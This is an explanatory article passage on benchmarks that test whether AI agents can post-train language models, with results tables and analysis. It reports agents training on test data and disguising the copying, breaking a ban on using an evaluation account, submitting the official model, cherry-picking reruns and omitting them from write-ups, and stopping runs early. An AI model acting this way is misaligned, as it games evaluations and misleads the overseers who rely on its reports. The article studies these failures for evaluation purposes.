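| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
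| Science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Part of the agent's gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. GPQA is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent, so the base models' 8.5 mostly reflects unusable answers. The agent's 25.5 is about what guessing would give. GPQA accounts for about a quarter of the rise in the weighted average, because the weights favour benchmarks where the official models are only slightly ahead of the base models. The base models also averaged 18.1 without any training when the researchers put worked examples in the prompt, so the best agent's training added only about five points more than those examples did.

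On narrow tasks, agents sometimes beat the official models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to score 89 per cent on function calling, where a model has to turn a request into a command with exactly the right values, while Google's own version scored 67 per cent. But Google was training a general assistant, and the agent could sacrifice the model's other abilities to improve this one.

The gap between the official models and the agents was widest in creative writing, where scores are win rates against Qwen3-1.7B, a small official model, as judged by GPT-5 mini. The official models averaged 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 8 per cent, and no agent scored above 10.2 per cent.

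The agents' choice of method may be part of the reason. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. None used PPO, and only one run used DPO. Some Claude agents added GRPO as a second stage on tasks with checkable answers. No agent trained a reward model, even for creative writing, where a strong one had proved essential in earlier experiments. *PostTrainBench* therefore gives almost no direct evidence on whether agents can build an RLHF pipeline. The agents were free to try, but ten hours on one GPU left little time for it.

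The results also needed checking. The judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for using test data in 12 of 84 runs. In one, the agent had copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 gave up on fine-tuning in one task and submitted the official model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling test because the public dataset labels the test questions "train". A team that hands post-training to an agent needs a person or another reliable program to check where the training data came from.

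### Copying a stronger model

Distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's outputs, is a well-known way to improve the small model quickly. In the simplest version, the stronger model writes answers and the small model learns to reproduce them token by token. A 500-token answer gives the small model 500 corrections, whereas a program that checks the final result gives it one number. Distillation also works on problems the small model never solves, which are useless for reinforcement learning.

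If distillation is allowed, a high score shows that an agent can find or generate good data and train on it, but not that it could improve a model when no stronger one is available to copy. *PostTrainBench* banned agents from generating training data with the OpenAI account they had for evaluation, but they could download public datasets, many of which contain stronger models' answers. In the HumanEval run, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for the Magicoder dataset, whose solutions GPT-3.5 had written.

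During one creative-writing task, GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke the ban. It acknowledged the rule after two and a half hours, but after several failed training runs, with about three hours left, it used the account to generate examples anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was by then no longer in the text available to the model.

Human developers also use distillation. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widespread in that year's frontier recipes, and the small official Qwen3 models in the table were distilled from larger ones. Rank and colleagues expect agents to need distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods to catch up with the official models.

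The later version of *PostTrainBench*, at the ICML conference, gives 27.9 per cent for the best agent. This is broadly comparable with the earlier 23.2 per cent because the time limit, the GPU and the official average of 51.1 per cent are the same, though a result from a version with looser rules on distillation would not be. Agents were also improving fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9 per cent, less than half the score Claude Opus 4.6 reached about six months later.

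### Building multi-turn reinforcement learning

*SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2026) reported a test that required agents to use reinforcement learning. One of its six tasks was to train GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to fix software by typing commands. Agents had 12 hours on four Nvidia GB300 GPUs and no internet access. The rules banned supervised fine-tuning and distillation, so every improvement had to come from rewards.

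The training was multi-turn. The policy wrote a command, a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) ran it, and the policy received the output before writing the next command. At the end, a program tested the result and calculated the reward. In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, the policy writes one answer and receives a score. The researchers supplied 655 training tasks with tests, the sandbox and a minimal framework. The agent had to choose the algorithm, divide the GPUs between generation and training, and build the system that generated rollouts, trained the policy and copied its weights.

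The score is the average of two success rates, one on 73 tasks similar to the training tasks and one on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which the agents never saw. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model for 12 hours with an expert-built recipe from Miles, an open framework.

| Who built the training system | Score | Cost of the agent's model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts (Miles) | 0.539 | – |
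| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.533 | $62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.530 | $11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.517 | $85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight agent | 0.442 | $1 |
| Nobody (the untrained model) | 0.384 | – |
| MiniMax M3 with the Codex harness | 0.182 | $12 |

The top two agents were level with the experts. The models trained by Claude Opus 5.5 and by Miles each solved 90 of the 173 tasks. Their scores differ only because the two sets of tasks have equal weight but different sizes. The model trained by Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower, but its difference from Miles's was not statistically significant either.

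The agents were at a disadvantage because they had to write and debug their systems within the 12 hours, while the Miles run could use all 12 for training. But the Miles recipe was published for different hardware, and Zhou and colleagues had to adapt it to the four GPUs and a different harness. A specialist with time to tune it for this task might have scored higher. Matching Miles therefore shows that an agent can replace a good published recipe, but not that it can replace the specialists who could improve that recipe.

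### Why most of the agents failed

Eight of the eleven agents scored significantly below Miles. All eight used open-weight models, and seven of them improved the policy by too little to distinguish from noise. Most had produced a program that ran and collected rollouts but hardly changed the policy.

Some agents submitted a model after only one to four updates, while the models submitted by the three leading agents had 60 to 98. Others lost their updates to rounding. Near 0.02, the numbers that BF16 can represent are about 0.00012 apart, so if an update should change a parameter of about 0.02 by 0.000001, the new value rounds back to the old one. A hundred such updates leave the parameter unchanged, although the program reports a completed step each time. The leading agents made their updates large enough not to be rounded away.

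In other runs, the program reloaded the optimiser's saved state, which kept the learning rate stuck at an early value, or omitted the trained experts from the submitted model. MiniMax M3 made the policy much worse. It trained adapters for 72 steps at a high learning rate, using only rollouts from the untrained model, and omitted the sandbox's output from the training text, so the policy learned to write commands without seeing the results that had prompted them.

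Human engineers have made very similar mistakes, such as the frozen adapters in the experiments on very small models, which had the same effect. Experience helps with such faults because engineers learn to check whether the parameters have changed. In these runs, only the three agents built on Claude and GPT models avoided or corrected enough of these faults.

The leading agents also made good design decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol independently chose to train only the 1.5 billion parameters outside the experts, a twentieth of the model. In BF16, those parameters take up 3 GB, compared with 60 GB for the whole model, and Claude Opus 5.5 could copy them to the generating GPUs in about 0.8 seconds. It used three of the four GPUs for rollouts, trained asynchronously and corrected for the difference between the training and inference engines' probabilities. It also saved several versions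 of the policy and used held-out tasks to choose among them. The three leading agents trained on between 4,259 and 8,193 rollouts, compared with 3,840 for Miles.

But an agent's success can vary from run to run. In another task, which was to build an engine for generating text, Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort. Its engine beat SGLang, a mature human-built one, at the medium level and the two highest, but not at the other two. The four runs below the highest level all stopped early, despite instructions to use the full time, and the earlier they stopped, the worse the engine was. A team that relies on one run of an agent may get a result well below what the same model can do.

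### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test from the research group Epoch AI. In InnovationEval, agents had to invent a post-training method that improved on a strong existing one. For comparison, Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, over 60 times as many as the agents in the Singularity-Bench task.

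GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15 per cent. The method also seems to have been copied from earlier ones. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the good ones. This can make even a useless method look effective. If its score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The transcripts show that both models knew reruns could inflate their results, and Claude Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. A reader without expertise could easily have believed either write-up.

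Owen and Bye conclude that agents still have trouble carrying out ideas, as well as coming up with them. In another part of the test, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised details of SDPO from their training data. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments.

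The agents that matched Miles used GRPO, an algorithm that had been public for more than two years and that many open frameworks include. SDPO first appeared in January 2026, so models had fewer examples to learn from. That may explain why even models that knew the method struggled with it, although the two tests also used different models. If so, agents will reduce the need for specialists most where engineers have already published a lot about how to do the work.

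*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes two case studies. In each, agents worked on the main question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

Results on RSI Bench, from the data company Scale AI, seem at first to contradict the good results on Singularity-Bench. RSI Bench has 45 tasks across ten areas of AI development, and an agent's score is how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect result it closes. Yi and Gosai (2026) report in *Introducing RSI Bench* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 per cent of the gap on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 closed 25 to 26 per cent.

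Most of the apparent conflict comes from the scoring. On the Singularity-Bench task, the untrained model scored 0.384 out of a possible 1. By RSI Bench's formula, Claude Opus 5.5 closed 24 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, but the human-built recipe closed only 25 per cent. An agent can therefore score low on RSI Bench and still match human engineers, so ranking it against them requires a comparison on the same task.

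### What the agents did not have to do

People had defined success in the Singularity-Bench task before the agents started. Each of the 655 training tasks came with a program that checked whether the policy had completed it. This is a great advantage for an agent, which can change the code, run the tests and find out within hours whether the change helped. It also means the agents built a pipeline for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. They needed much of the same machinery as RLHF, including rollouts, policy updates and weight copying, but no annotators or reward model.

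People usually have to prepare this kind of setting. When Hugging Face had an agent run a series of experiments on training data for models that process images and text, its staff first wrote the agent's tools, prepared the training code and trained a baseline. They then froze the training and scoring code, so that the loop would stop and notify them if the agent changed that code. The agent then worked mostly without help, except when the staff had to stop the loop to fix something.

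Neither *PostTrainBench* nor Singularity-Bench requires an agent to collect human judgements. An agent building a complete RLHF pipeline would have to write guidelines, recruit annotators with the right knowledge, notice when annotators make the same mistake, and test the reward model on answers the policy has not yet learned to write. The RLOps survey showed that training frameworks offer little help with the decisions these tasks involve.

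Doctors wrote the grading criteria for the health task in *PostTrainBench*. Kimi K2.5 read the evaluation files, extracted the criteria and wrote training data to match them. Rank and colleagues counted this as contamination, but it also shows how much of the expertise was already in the benchmark. A company that wants its own model to give good medical advice would first have to pay someone to write such criteria.

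Agents may well be able to do more of this work than anyone has measured. They can draft guidelines, calculate agreement between annotators and look for labels that favour confident answers. Language models already judge general chat and summaries cheaply. A fair test would give an agent a budget for annotators and have a separate group of people judge the finished model. Repeating this test for every new agent would be slow and expensive, which is probably one reason benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can score.

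Deciding what counts as good behaviour takes more than skill. In the ibuprofen example, OpenAI's two sets of guidelines favoured different answers. A capable agent could build a pipeline for either and explain the likely effects of each. But the choice between them depends on how much risk the company is willing to accept for its users, however good the training system is. A poor choice can also look like a success, since an agent told to maximise users' approval would have had no reason to reject the flattering version of GPT-4o.
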